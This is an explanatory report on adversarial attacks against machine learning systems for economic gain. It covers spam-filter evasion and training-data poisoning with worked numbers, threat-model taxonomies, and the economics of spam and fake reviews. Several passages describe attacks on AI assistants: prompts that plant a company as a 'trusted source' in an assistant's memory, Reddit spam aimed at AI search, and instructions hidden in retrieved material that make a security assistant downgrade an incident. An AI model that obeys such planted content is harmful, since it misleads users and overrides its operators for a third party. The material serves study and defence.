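# Attacks on machine learning systems for economic gain: the threat model and the limits of traditional defences

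## How learning systems use data, and who gains when they err

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a computer works out a rule from examples, instead of a programmer writing the rule by hand. Email providers use it to block junk mail, shopping sites to find fake reviews, and auditors to pick suspicious accounts out of thousands. AI assistants that answer questions in ordinary language are also built with it. In all these settings, somebody stands to make money from a wrong answer. Adversarial machine learning is the study of what such people can do to a learning system and how its owner can resist them. Spam filtering is one of its oldest cases and still the easiest to follow.

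### The parts of an email filter

A company that wants to filter spam from its staff's email starts with old messages that people have labelled "spam" or "legitimate". These are the training data. A learning algorithm uses them to produce a model, which is a rule that assigns one of the two labels to any message. The new messages that arrive once the model is in use are the deployment data. The model is one part of a system that also includes the mail accounts, the software that unpacks each message, other filters such as lists of blocked senders, and the people who check the junk folder.

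There is little mystery in the step from data to model. Many filters, as Wittel and Wu explain in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, reduce a message to a set of features, chiefly its words, and ignore their order. A simple learning algorithm called naive Bayes then counts how often each word turns up in spam and in legitimate mail. For a new message the model adds up one number per word:

score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

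Suppose the training data consist of 500 spam messages and 500 legitimate ones, so that the first term is zero. The word "refinance" occurs in 100 of the spam messages and 2 of the legitimate ones. Because it is 50 times as common in spam, it adds the natural logarithm of 50, about 3.9, to the score. "Meeting" occurs in 5 spam messages and 100 legitimate ones, so it subtracts about 3.0. A message whose only informative word is "refinance" therefore scores 3.9, which means the odds that it is spam are 50 to 1. Current filters use much richer models, but the same terms apply.

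The model can err in two ways. Security researchers, including Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) in *The security of machine learning*, call the harmful class "positive". A false negative is therefore a harmful input that the system lets through, and a false positive is a harmless input that it blocks. The two errors rarely do equal harm. Fawcett writes in *"In vivo" spam filtering* that a false negative in email is a slight irritation, whereas a false positive can destroy an important message without a trace. In one calculation, Fawcett assumes that a false positive is ten times as harmful as a false negative. The company should then block a message only when the odds of spam exceed ten to one, which in the example means a score above 2.3. The message about refinancing is still blocked. However, only the user knows the true ratio of harm, and researchers have tried values from 1 to 100.

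### Why past accuracy stands in for future accuracy

The company has to choose its model before the mail that the model will sort exists. All it can measure is error on mail it already has. Barreno and colleagues write the usual way of choosing as a minimisation. Among all candidate models *f*, the learning algorithm picks the one with the smallest value of

Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f)

where *x* is a training message, *y* its true label, and ℓ a penalty for each wrong answer. The second term, ρ(*f*), measures how complicated the model is, and the weight λ sets how much that counts. It is there to discourage a model that has in effect memorised the training messages.

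This formula does not refer to future mail, so applying its results to future mail requires an extra premise, the stationarity assumption, that training data and deployment data come from the same probability distribution. Under this assumption, old and new messages are random draws from the same unchanging pool, so a low error rate on old messages is evidence of a low error rate on new ones, just as a poll of a thousand voters is evidence about the electorate. Developers usually set some labelled messages aside during training and test the model on those, because its error rate on the messages it was fitted to would be misleadingly low. If the model errs on 20 of 1,000 such messages, the measured error rate is 2%, and under the stationarity assumption the rate on future mail very probably lies between 1% and 3%.

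That is a strong result from a modest amount of data, and it explains why developers trust test scores so much. But the 2% is an average over random draws, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular message or about messages a sender chooses deliberately. Someone who found out which messages the filter gets wrong, and sent only those, would meet an error rate close to 100% from a filter whose measured accuracy was 98%. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) describe the hidden premise more broadly in *Adversarial Classification*, writing that essentially all data mining algorithms assume the process that generates the data is independent of what the data miner does.

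### Drift and deliberate shift

Email violates the stationarity assumption even when nobody is trying to fool a filter. In an archive of spam from 2002, Fawcett found that the word "christmas" surged late in the year. The proportion of spam also changes. In one user's mailbox, the daily share ranged from 32% to 90% within a month. These changes are drift, meaning change over time that nobody makes to mislead the model.

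Drift can come from spammers too. In April 2003 they advertised decks of "Iraq's Most Wanted" playing cards so heavily that the *New York Times* wrote about it. For a while the words in those advertisements were good signs of spam, but the campaign soon died down and most of the words stopped being useful for detecting it. The advertisers had chosen them to describe the cards, and would presumably have used the same ones if no filter had existed.

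Spammers break up words with stray punctuation or invisible formatting codes, so that a person can still read the word but a filter looking for it finds nothing. Fawcett gives the example of "v.ia.g.ra", which nobody would write if no filter existed. The sender makes this shift deliberately, because the model errs on it.

If the spammer adds the word "meeting" to the refinancing message, its score falls from 3.9 to 0.9, which is below the cut-off of 2.3, and the message reaches the inbox. The spammer does not need to know the arithmetic and can try words until one works. Which words work depends on the mail used to train the filter, so against a filter trained on a florist's mail the right word might be "tulips". A cut-off of zero would still have blocked the altered message, but the company raised the cut-off to protect its staff from false positives, which made the filter easier to evade.

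Drift makes the distribution of messages depend on the date, while a deliberate shift makes it depend on the model. Dalvi and colleagues argue that methods built for drift cannot simply be reused against deliberate shifts, because they allow for data that change with time but not for data that change in response to the classifier. Retraining a filter on recent mail works against Christmas advertising, since December's vocabulary does not react to the filter. But spammers do react to it, and retraining changes what they are reacting to. Over several rounds, email providers blocked stock subject lines such as "MAKE MONEY FAST!" and then telltale words in the body; spammers broke up the words with punctuation; filters stripped out the punctuation and treated it as further evidence of spam; and spammers began to add common English words to their messages.

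A chart of word frequencies will not always distinguish a deliberate change from an accidental one, since a sudden rise in some word looks the same whatever its cause. The cause still matters because it affects what the owner should expect next. A deliberate shift can also begin in the training data. A company that retrains on the mail it receives lets outsiders write part of its next training set, and Barreno and colleagues point out that some control over either the training data or the deployment data is enough to break the assumption.

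### Who gains from an error

A spammer gains a chance of a sale each time an advertisement passes the filter. A seller who buys five-star reviews gains when the platform fails to detect and remove them. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026) describes sellers who pay for such reviews with free products or commissions, in deals often arranged openly on Facebook. A company bidding for a contract gains if the customer's filter blocks an email containing a rival's lower offer. A firm that hides fraud gains when an auditor's or regulator's screening model classifies its accounts as normal. A company also gains customers when an AI assistant recommends its product for some reason other than merit.

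The last of these is the newest, and companies are already trying it. Over 60 days, researchers at Microsoft (2026) found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies that tried to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory, the facts it keeps between conversations. Typically, a visitor who clicked a "Summarize with AI" button on a company's website sent the assistant a request for a summary along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. All 31 companies were legitimate businesses. Microsoft calls the technique "AI Recommendation Poisoning", although the instruction reaches the model as deployment data and does not alter the training data. The 50 prompts were attempts, and their success varied between assistants and over time. In several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier.

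Other companies target the web pages that assistants read. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reports that sellers of peptides spammed a Reddit forum for "biohackers" to influence what ChatGPT and Google's AI tell people. The practice is called generative engine optimization, and Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) presents it as the successor to raising a website's search ranking. Errors are harder to define here than in email, where a labelled message has a right answer. A question about the best invoicing software may have several, and an honest firm with a clear product page also hopes that an assistant will recommend it.

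*AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes tests in which the company Podqi asked three assistants where to buy some 151 brands. Risky sites, such as shops that impersonated a real retailer, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Answers that included such a site endorsed it in 57% of cases and warned against it in only 9%. These rates do not measure how many of the sites' operators had set out to manipulate an assistant. Operators can profit from these errors whether or not they caused them, which gives others a reason to start causing them.

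Most of these people want particular errors. A spammer gains nothing from a filter that lets in a competitor's advertisements. The bidder wants one message to disappear. If the customer receives 10,000 messages in the period, that false positive lowers the filter's accuracy by a hundredth of a percentage point, too little for anyone watching the overall figure to notice. When accuracy does fall visibly, the fall is often a by-product. If spammers pad their messages with everyday words and the filter retrains on them, it may start to block honest mail that contains the same words. Wittel and Wu thought this effect needed study. An attacker may also want the filter to fail so broadly that users lose confidence in it and switch it off, which Barreno and colleagues warn could happen. This would also help a spammer get advertisements read.

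### From spam filters to AI assistants

Attacks on learning filters drew public attention in January 2004, when John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the POPFile filter, explained at a conference at MIT how to beat one. According to a BBC article quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), he had mailed himself the same message 10,000 times with random words added to each copy, and had trained a second, "evil" filter on the copies that got through, to learn which words to add. Atwood stresses in *POPFile vs. POPFile* that the method works only if the sender can find out which copies arrived, for instance from an image that the recipient's mail program fetches from the sender's server.

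Wittel and Wu tried a cruder attack that needed no such feedback. They padded a short spam message with words from a list of common English words, making 1,000 versions for each amount of padding. With 100 added words, the filter SpamBayes accepted 943 of the 1,000 versions as legitimate and marked the other 57 "unsure". A second filter, CRM114, caught every one. Also in 2004, Dalvi and colleagues modelled the contest mathematically as a game in which the classifier and its adversary each choose a strategy that takes the other's into account. The companies that Microsoft found in 2026 were playing a version of this game against AI assistants, some using a ready-made software package sold as a "growth hack".

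Over those two decades, attackers have been able to exploit weaknesses in the learning algorithm, alter the training data, or alter the deployment data.

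## The threat model: what the attacker wants, knows and can change

Which of these options an attacker has depends on who the attacker is. A spammer can send messages to a company but cannot edit its training data directly, whereas a contractor who labels the data can. A defence that stops the spammer may not stop the contractor, so calling a filter "secure" is incomplete without specifying the attacker. Security engineers therefore begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can change and can afford.

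### What the attacker wants

Barreno and colleagues sort attacks along three axes. The first, influence, separates "causative" attacks (poisoning), which affect training, from "exploratory" attacks (mostly evasion), which do not. The second separates integrity attacks, which get harmful inputs accepted, from availability attacks, which get harmless inputs blocked or make the system useless. The third runs from targeted attacks, which aim to cause errors on particular inputs, to indiscriminate attacks, which aim to do so on a wide class of inputs. The influence axis describes what the attacker can do, and the other two describe what the attacker wants. Together the axes give eight classes, and Barreno and colleagues describe an attack on an email filter for each.

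| Attack | Targeted | Indiscriminate |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity, through training | Teach the filter to accept one particular spam message | Teach it to accept any one of several spam messages |
| Availability, through training | Teach the filter to block one legitimate message | Teach it to block much of the legitimate mail |
| Integrity, without training | Disguise one chosen spam message | Disguise whichever spam message gets through |
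| Availability, without training | Flood one person's inbox with unwanted replies | Flood several inboxes, such as those of a whole organisation |

A spammer can teach a filter to accept spam by sending harmless messages that contain the words of a planned advertisement. Barreno and colleagues give the example of the sales pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!", which the spammer can rewrite as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only checks which words occur cannot distinguish the two. If it trains on the harmless version as legitimate mail, it becomes more likely to accept the advertisement. The attack works only if this training happens before the advertising campaign starts, and it is harder to make the filter accept words that strongly indicate spam, such as "Viagra".

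An attacker can teach a filter to block honest mail by sending spam that contains ordinary business words. The filter comes to treat those words as signs of spam. A bidder who wants a rival's offer blocked could try this with the names of the rival and the product.

A spammer with no influence on training can still disguise messages, for instance by breaking up words with punctuation. A spammer with several campaigns can try them all and keep whichever gets through, though a burst of trial messages may attract attention.

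In the last row, the attacker sends spam with the victim's address as the sender. Bounce messages, holiday replies and angry complaints then bury the victim's real mail. The filter makes no error, since none of these replies is spam. Availability attacks that exploit the learning component without access to training are uncommon. Barreno and colleagues suspect that someone who wants to disrupt a service and cannot influence training has easier ways to do it. Such attacks are also uncommon because a false positive affects a message that somebody else wrote. Without access to training, spammers can change only their own messages, and the model continues to treat everyone else's as before.

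Some attacks get round this obstacle. An attacker can forge intrusions that seem to come from an honest computer, so that a security system blocks it, or can send a mail filter so many images to analyse that all mail slows down. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls attacks that exhaust a model's computing resources "energy-latency attacks". AI assistants read outsiders' web pages together with the user's question, so the author of a page can spoil the answer to somebody else's question.

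The meanings of "integrity" and "availability" vary between sources. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) used "availability" for attacks that cause so many false positives and false negatives that the system becomes unusable. By 2010 the usual sign of an availability attack was a false positive. Under this later definition, the bidder who makes the filter block one rival offer has mounted a targeted availability attack. Under NIST's definitions, the same attack fits better as an integrity attack, because the mail service continues as normal and the filter produces the one output that the bidder wants. The 2010 definition is more convenient for email because it ties each class of attack to one kind of error.

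### What the attacker knows

An attacker may know the training data, the features that the system extracts from each input, the learning algorithm and the resulting model. Researchers usually describe how much an attacker knows by the colour of a box. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who knows everything about the system, including the training data, the structure of the model and the settings of the learning algorithm. In the running example, a white-box spammer knows the 1,000 labelled messages, the list of words that count, the weight of each word and the cut-off of 2.3. The spammer can therefore work out, without sending any test messages, that adding "meeting" will get the refinancing message through the filter.

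A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model or its training data, but may be able to submit inputs and see the results. For example, a spammer can open an account with an email provider and send messages to it. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge. A spammer might know that the filter counts words and uses naive Bayes, but have never seen the company's mail. The spammer can collect similar mail elsewhere, train a substitute filter on it, and test messages on the substitute.

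Owners can hide only some of this information from attackers. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues treated the learning algorithm as common knowledge, which is standard practice in security. An attacker who knows the algorithm could need only a few well-chosen probes to map which inputs a model accepts, while one who doesn't might need a number proportional to the size of the whole input space. They thought owners could realistically hide the features when only a few copies of a system are in use. For a spam filter, training data are harder to hide, because they are useful only if they resemble real mail, which spammers also receive.

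Attackers can also acquire knowledge they lack at the start. In model extraction, or model theft, they submit many inputs, record the outputs, and use these to build a copy. The copy does not have to be exact to be useful for practising attacks. Vassilev and colleagues note that extraction is often only a step towards other attacks, since it gives a black-box attacker some of the advantages of a white-box one. The "evil" filter that Graham-Cumming trained in 2004 on the messages that got through was a crude copy of this sort. Privacy attacks, which reveal what the training data contained, can also help, because a spammer who learns what legitimate mail the filter trained on has a better idea of which words to add.

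Papers use the terms "white-box", "gray-box" and "black-box" inconsistently. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, reviewed 88 papers from four leading security conferences. One paper calls an attacker with no access to the training data "white-box", while another calls nearly the same attacker "gray-box". Newer papers also differ. In *Keep It Real* (2025), the "black-box" attacker can use the classifier's gradients, which show how each small change to an input would alter the output. The term there refers to an added defence that the attacker does not know about. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), the "black-box" attacker knows what type of features the detector uses and gets a score for every file submitted. Apruzzese and colleagues would replace these labels with a statement, for each component of the system,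 of whether the attacker's knowledge is perfect, limited or zero. This takes longer to write, but readers will understand the attacker in the same way.

### What the attacker can change

The NIST taxonomy of March 2025 lists six capabilities that an attacker may have against models that classify or predict. An ordinary email sender has some of them.

| Capability | What it means for an email filter | Does an ordinary sender have it? |
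|---|---|---|
| Testing data control | Changing the messages that the trained filter receives | Yes, for the sender's own messages |
| Query access | Submitting messages and learning the result | In part: anyone can submit, but the sender needs an account behind the same filter, or some other feedback, to see the result |
| Training data control | Adding or changing training messages | Only if the company trains on mail it receives |
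| Label limit | Having no say over the labels of training messages | Usually, because staff or users do the labelling |
| Model control | Changing the weights of words | No |
| Source code control | Changing the training software or the libraries it uses | No |

Unlike the others, "label limit" describes a restriction on the attacker, and it does not always hold. If a provider learns from users who click "not spam", a spammer who opens accounts there can label messages too. Model control and source code control normally require a break-in, an accomplice, or a position as a supplier. Supplier positions are more common than they may sound, because many companies start from a model that somebody else has trained.

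For AI assistants and other systems that generate text, Vassilev and colleagues add "resource control", the ability to modify documents or web pages that the model will read while it is in use. Every seller with a product page has this ability. An assistant receives instructions and data through the same channel, so it may follow a sentence on the page that looks like an instruction. An ordinary customer of an assistant also has full query access, and can rephrase a question many times to see which pages the assistant relies on. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), the draft of NIST's next edition, is still arranged by goals, capabilities and knowledge. It concentrates on agentic systems, which carry out tasks by taking actions, and NIST (2026) is accepting comments on it until 18 December.

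*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who build or run AI systems about what outsiders can access. Almost a third (32.8%) let outsiders both submit inputs and see the outputs, while a quarter gave them no access. Only 6.6% let outsiders access the training data. That figure understates the opportunity for poisoning, because an attacker can also plant material in the sources the data comes from. Among those who kept their training data closed, about 17% had taken more than half of it from public sources such as the internet. Nearly half of all participants (48.1%) adapted models from third parties, which gives those third parties control over the model. The survey closed in July 2023 and left out people who worked only with tools like ChatGPT, so it is a better guide to filters and classifiers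 than to today's assistants.

### Two games between a spammer and a filter

Barreno and colleagues combine goals, knowledge and capabilities in two games. In the game without influence on training, the moves are as follows.

1. The defender chooses H, a learning algorithm.
2. The attacker chooses A_E, a procedure for producing deployment data.
3. The training data X come from a distribution P_T, which the attacker cannot affect.
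4. The learning algorithm produces the model, f = H(X).
5. The attacker's procedure produces the distribution of deployment data, P_E = A_E(X, f).
6. The deployment data E come from P_E, and the total cost to the defender is

Σ C(x, f(x), y), summed over every (x, y) in E

Here *x* is a message, *y* is its true label and f(x) is the label the model gives it. The function C measures how much harm that combination does. Both players choose procedures for handling data they may not have seen yet. The attacker's procedure, written A_E(X, f), can depend on the training data and the model, but how much the attacker knows about either varies.

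Suppose the company's choice, H, is to use naive Bayes and block messages only when the odds of spam exceed ten to one. The spammer has 1,000 copies of the refinancing advertisement to send. With full knowledge of the model, A_E could be "find the word that lowers the score most and add it". With feedback alone, it could be "try different words on a few copies and use the one that works". Training gives each word the same weight as before. A false negative costs 1, a false positive 10 and a correct answer 0. If the spammer sends the advertisement unaltered, the filter blocks every copy and the campaign adds nothing to the total cost. If A_E adds "meeting", all 1,000 copies get through and the total cost rises by 1,000.

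In the game with influence on training, the attacker's move has an extra part.

1. The defender chooses H.
2. The attacker chooses A_T, a procedure for producing training data, as well as A_E.
3. A_T determines the distribution of training data, P_T, and X comes from it.
4. The rest follows as before: f = H(X), then P_E = A_E(X, f), then E and the total cost.

A real attacker rarely controls all of P_T, and a small part can be enough. Say the spammer gets *n* harmless messages containing "refinance" into the training data, where staff correctly label them legitimate. The word now occurs in 100 spam messages and 2 + *n* legitimate ones. When these counts go into the naive Bayes formula, the sizes of the two classes cancel out, and the advertisement scores

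log [100 / (2 + n)]

provided that its other words remain equally common in spam and legitimate mail. With *n* = 0 this is the old score of 3.9. With *n* = 9 it is 2.2, which is under the cut-off. Nine messages, less than 1% of the training data, are enough to let the whole campaign through unaltered. The cost is 1,000 again, but the spammer no longer has to put a stray "meeting" into the sales pitch.

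The spammer could instead attack availability by getting *m* spam messages that contain "meeting" into the training data. An honest message whose only informative word is "meeting" would then score log [(5 + m) / 100], and the filter would start to block it at *m* = 996. Each false positive costs 10. If the company blocked mail at even odds, either attack would take about a hundred messages. Because it requires odds of ten to one, the availability attack takes roughly ten times as many messages and the integrity attack roughly a tenth as many. Filters that weigh many words at once have the same trade-off, though the numbers are less neat.

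The taxonomy's influence axis determines which of the two games is being played, and the other axes determine the shape of C. For an indiscriminate integrity attack, C is high for many kinds of false negative, while for the bidder it is high for one message and close to zero for everything else. Barreno and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that whatever harms the defender benefits the attacker to a similar degree. Spam often breaks this assumption, because an advertisement that annoys 1,000 people and sells nothing harms the company but earns the spammer nothing.

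The order of the moves also matters. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) describes attacks on deployed models as Stackelberg games, in which the defender commits to a choice first and an attacker who can inspect or query the model responds. A spammer who can do neither has to choose A_E without knowing the defender's choice. When the attacker can respond, P_E will generally differ from P_T, and the stationarity assumption fails. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, trace most attacks on learning systems to such a mismatch. Both games last a single round, whereas real spammers and defenders play many.

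### Why the model alone is too small a target

In a real system, other software prepares the model's input, and other software or people act on its output. Papernot and colleagues include this whole path in their threat model because an attacker can interfere anywhere along it. The games leave out these steps, so an input goes straight to the model and the model's answer alone decides the outcome.

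An email filter might unpack messages with software that cannot read text inside pictures. If the spammer puts the advertisement in a picture, the model never receives the word "refinance", and its output is reasonable for the input it does receive. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a similar attack on image recognition, in which the software that resizes a picture turns it into a different picture. The attack succeeds even though the model labels the new picture correctly. Someone who knew every weight in the model but nothing about the resizing would not find this attack.

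Other parts of the system make the attacker's task harder. Apruzzese and colleagues, who include an employee of Facebook's parent company Meta, describe how Facebook deals with spam in four layers:

- The automation layer looks for scripts and bots, and so stops anyone who fires off a rapid series of test posts.
- The access layer looks for fake accounts, stolen accounts and other permissions that the user obtained improperly.
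- The activity layer looks for accounts that behave unlike normal users. Few people buy from any single spam post, so spammers have to post a great deal.
- The application layer examines the content itself. The models that research papers usually attack are in this layer.

A spammer must get past all four layers, and when a post disappears, the spammer usually cannot tell which layer caught it. Facebook may also respond to identical posts in different ways: banning the user, removing the post, showing a CAPTCHA or waiting. This makes it hard to carry out a black-box attack that needs thousands of clear answers from one classifier.

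Apruzzese and colleagues call a system "invisible" if the people subject to it may not learn whether it has reached a decision, when, or why. A regulator's screening model is one example. If a firm files false accounts and no inspector comes, the model may have classified the accounts as normal, or an overworked official may have ignored its alarm. The firm cannot file a slightly different version the next day to find out. For such a system, A_E has to rest on what the firm already knows or can guess about the warning signs regulators look for.

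AI assistants also extend the system to include the web pages they read, the memories they store and the tools they can use. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) describes an assistant that ranks security alerts for a company. An attacker plants an instruction in material that the assistant later retrieves, causing it to downgrade a serious incident. A test that looked only for break-ins would miss this attack, because nobody stole a password or entered a server.

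They count a failure as a successful attack only if an attacker could feasibly have caused it under an explicit threat model, so not every bad answer is an attack.

### The strongest attacker or a likely one

Barreno and colleagues follow the custom in computer security of overestimating the attacker's knowledge and power when in doubt. An owner who overestimates the attacker only wastes money on defence, whereas one who underestimates the attacker may lose what the system was there to protect. Vassilev and colleagues similarly argue that white-box attacks, though they rest on very strong assumptions, are useful for testing a system against the worst case. Another reason to assume a knowledgeable attacker is that secrets tend to leak, through departing employees and through model extraction.

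Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers may study all-knowing attackers, but want more attention to likely ones, because defences cost money and companies deal first with the threats they meet most often. In an online exchange they reproduce, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, asked why anyone should give priority to such sophisticated attacks when so many attacks that are more common already get past detection. The access figures from Grosse and colleagues also support a focus on likely attackers. White-box evasion requires access to both the model and its inputs, and only 4.1% of participants reported that outsiders had both. When access to the model was not required, the share rose to 34.6%. Research on poisoning also tends to make assumptions that don't match common practice. Of 16 papers compared with the survey, 13 let the attacker alter 10–30% of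 the training data, whereas most participants took either a large part of their data from public sources or none. Even so, the survey found that the basic conditions for all six types of attack it covered do occur in practice.

The most direct evidence about real attackers comes from a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 4,600 pages from July 2022 that the detector had classified with low confidence, and collected 100 that looked like deliberate attempts to mislead it. Phishers had blurred or cropped logos, changed the style of a company's name, or left it out. Little of this resembled the calculated changes in research papers, but the phishers still had some success, even though they could not see the detector. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they cannot prove how anyone made a given page. Their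 method also probably missed the best attacks, because it excluded any page that the detector had confidently misclassified as harmless.

The paper's anonymous reviewers thought it reasonable to design a defence for attackers who can only submit queries, but unreasonable to rely on one that works only because the attacker does not know what the defender is doing. In the running example, a limit on the number of test messages per account still restricts a spammer who knows about it, whereas a secret list of trusted words stops working once someone guesses it. Apruzzese and colleagues called the objection legitimate, but replied that a defence against a likely attacker can still be worth having.

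Each side is right about a different decision. Anyone testing whether a defence works should assume that the attacker knows about it, because otherwise the test may measure only how well the defence was kept secret. Deciding which defence to pay for first requires knowing which attacks are likely. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* sensibly tests its detectors against both kinds of attacker.

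It also shows that "strongest" is ambiguous. Its white-box attacker knows the whole model and alters the detector's features directly, which no real sender of malware can do. Its black-box attacker knows far less but has to deliver a Windows program that still runs. The white-box attacker's extra knowledge does not make it a better stand-in for a criminal. Similarly, a company that tests its email filter only against a spammer who knows everything about the model still assumes that the spammer will not put the advertisement in a picture.

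## What an attack costs and what it earns

An attack can be possible but not worth carrying out. Attackers who want money will mostly decide based on the profit they expect, and a short formula shows what that profit depends on.

### The break-even pass rate

For a campaign that sends many inputs in the hope of making sales,

profit = N × p × b × m − (S + F + E)

Here N is the number of inputs the attacker sends, p is the pass rate (the share that gets through), b is the number of buyers per input that passes, and m is the margin the attacker keeps on each sale. S is the cost of sending. F covers fixed costs, such as the time it takes to find a weakness in the filter. E stands for expected penalties, meaning the chance that somebody catches the attacker multiplied by the loss that would follow. Profit is zero when the pass rate equals

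p* = (S + F + E) / (N × b × m)

which is the break-even pass rate.

In an invented example, a spammer sends 10 million copies of the refinancing advertisement at a total cost of $1,000. One person buys for every 100,000 messages delivered, and each buyer brings in $50. If every message got through, 100 people would buy and the spammer would take in $5,000. The spammer therefore recovers the $1,000 if 20% of the messages get through, which is the break-even pass rate.

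| Pass rate | Messages delivered | Buyers | Income | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500,000 | 5 | $250 | −$750 |
| 20% | 2,000,000 | 20 | $1,000 | $0 |
| 40% | 4,000,000 | 40 | $2,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the filter passes 5% of the unaltered advertisements, and adding the word "meeting" raises this to 40%. The campaign then makes a profit of $1,000 instead of a loss of $750. The trick is worth $1,000 rather than the full $1,750 difference, because a spammer who did not know it would send nothing and lose nothing. A spammer should therefore spend at most $1,000, in money or time, on finding a trick that works for one campaign. A trick that works for ten campaigns is worth up to $10,000, so the filter's owner can make gaps less worth looking for by closing them quickly.

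A trick can also put buyers off. If the stray word "meeting" makes the advertisement look odd and halves the number of readers who buy, the campaign with a 40% pass rate only breaks even.

Sending more messages lowers the break-even pass rate only slightly when most of the cost is for sending. If $800 of the $1,000 pays for sending and $200 is fixed, doubling the campaign to 20 million messages raises the total cost to $1,800 and lowers the break-even pass rate from 20% to 18%. The rate can't fall below 16% at any volume, because every 10 million messages still cost $800 to send.

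### When the gain is a rival's loss

An availability attack sells nothing directly. Its gain is the business that a rival loses, or rather the part of it that comes to the attacker:

profit = q × L × s − costs

where q is the chance that the attack works, L is what the rival's lost business would be worth to the attacker, and s is the share of it that the attacker picks up.

A bidder may want a customer's filter to block a rival's lower offer. Suppose the contract would bring a profit of $50,000, the rival would otherwise win it, and the attack works one time in ten. If there are only two bidders, the attacker wins the contract whenever the attack works, so the expected gain is $5,000. If ten bidders remain once the rival is out, including the attacker, and each is equally likely to win, the expected gain falls to $500. The number of competitors matters much more here than the volume of messages,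 since the whole gain may depend on one message, and the attacker bears the full cost of the attack even though any remaining bidder may win the contract.

### What spam earned in 2008

Spammers do not publish their earnings, so for years people guessed at them. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured them by infiltrating the Storm botnet, a network of infected computers controlled by a remote operator. Storm's central servers sent orders through intermediate machines to the computers that mailed the spam. The researchers ran eight of these intermediate machines and changed the links in the orders passing through them so that they led to a harmless copy of the spammers' online pharmacy. The copy took no payment details, and the researchers counted a visit to its purchase page as a sale.

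| Stage of the pharmacy campaign | Number | Share of addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses on the mailing lists | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Messages that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Sales | 28 | 0.000008% |

Over 26 days the 28 sales would have brought in $2,731.88. The researchers estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of the botnet, so the whole campaign would have earned about $7,000 a day. By the same reasoning, Storm would have earned about $3.5 million if it had sent pharmacy spam without a break for a year, far less than the "millions and millions of dollars every day" that an IBM employee had claimed. Kanich and colleagues call this extrapolation dangerous and warn against applying their rates to other campaigns. With only 28 sales, luck alone could have moved the total by a third in either direction.

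Commercial spam senders charged a little under $80 per million messages, so a customer would have paid over $25,000 to send this campaign. The pharmacy programme would probably have kept about half the sales income, leaving the customer about $1,400. The customer would have broken even only if sending had been about 20 times cheaper.

Yet Storm kept sending pharmacy spam. Kanich and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the botnet's owners were selling on their own account. The pharmacy campaign and the campaign that spread Storm to new computers used almost identical mixes of email domains, and addresses harvested from infected computers turned up in both. Sending another million messages cost the owners almost nothing, and their main expense was the labour of perhaps two or three good programmers. A spammer who owned the network could therefore survive on a pass rate that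 could ruin one who paid for sending.

Good filters stopped nearly all of this spam. In the researchers' test accounts, about 7 in every 100,000 pharmacy messages reached a Gmail inbox, about 2 in 100,000 reached a Yahoo inbox, and none reached a Hotmail inbox. But the researchers also found many small email domains with no effective protection, and most of the 28 buyers probably used mailboxes on such domains. A spammer's pass rate is an average over everyone's filters, so spam can remain profitable even if one company blocks almost all of it.

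### What a fake review has to earn

Sellers who buy reviews face a similar calculation, but each input costs them much more. For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2021), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio sent research assistants into Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. Between October 2019 and June 2020, the assistants found about 1,500 products whose sellers were asking for fake reviews, and the researchers tracked those products' ratings and sales ranks.

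In a typical deal the reviewer buys the product, posts a five-star review, and gets a full refund through PayPal. About 15% of the products came with a commission as well, which averaged $6.24. Without a commission, one review costs the seller

P × (1 − λ + τ + f + c)

where P is the price, λ the seller's gross margin as a share of the price, τ the sales tax, f the PayPal fee and c Amazon's cut. Each additional genuine sale earns P × (λ − c). Dividing the cost by the earnings gives the number of extra sales that one fake review must produce:

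break-even sales = (1 − λ + τ + f + c) / (λ − c)

The seller refunds the product's price to the buyer but gets most of it back from Amazon. For a product that sells for $25 and costs $15 to make, the seller refunds $27.37 including tax and the fee, receives $23 from Amazon, and gives away goods worth $15. The review therefore costs $19.37. A genuine sale earns $8, so the review must bring in 2.4 sales to break even. If a better version costs $20 to make and sells at the same price, the review costs $24.37, a genuine sale earns only $3, and breaking even takes 8.1 sales. Fake reviews therefore pay best for products that are cheap to make relative to their price. The rise in the share of one-star reviews after sellers stopped buying reviews is consistent with this.

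A fake bad review of a rival's product is a much worse investment. For a rival product at the same $25 price, the attacker still refunds $27.37 but gets nothing back from Amazon, and gains only some of the customers the rival loses. If the lost customers spread evenly over ten other products, each sale the rival loses earns the attacker an average of 80 cents, so the rival has to lose 35 sales for the review to pay for itself. He and colleagues think this is why sellers on Amazon are unlikely to buy such reviews.

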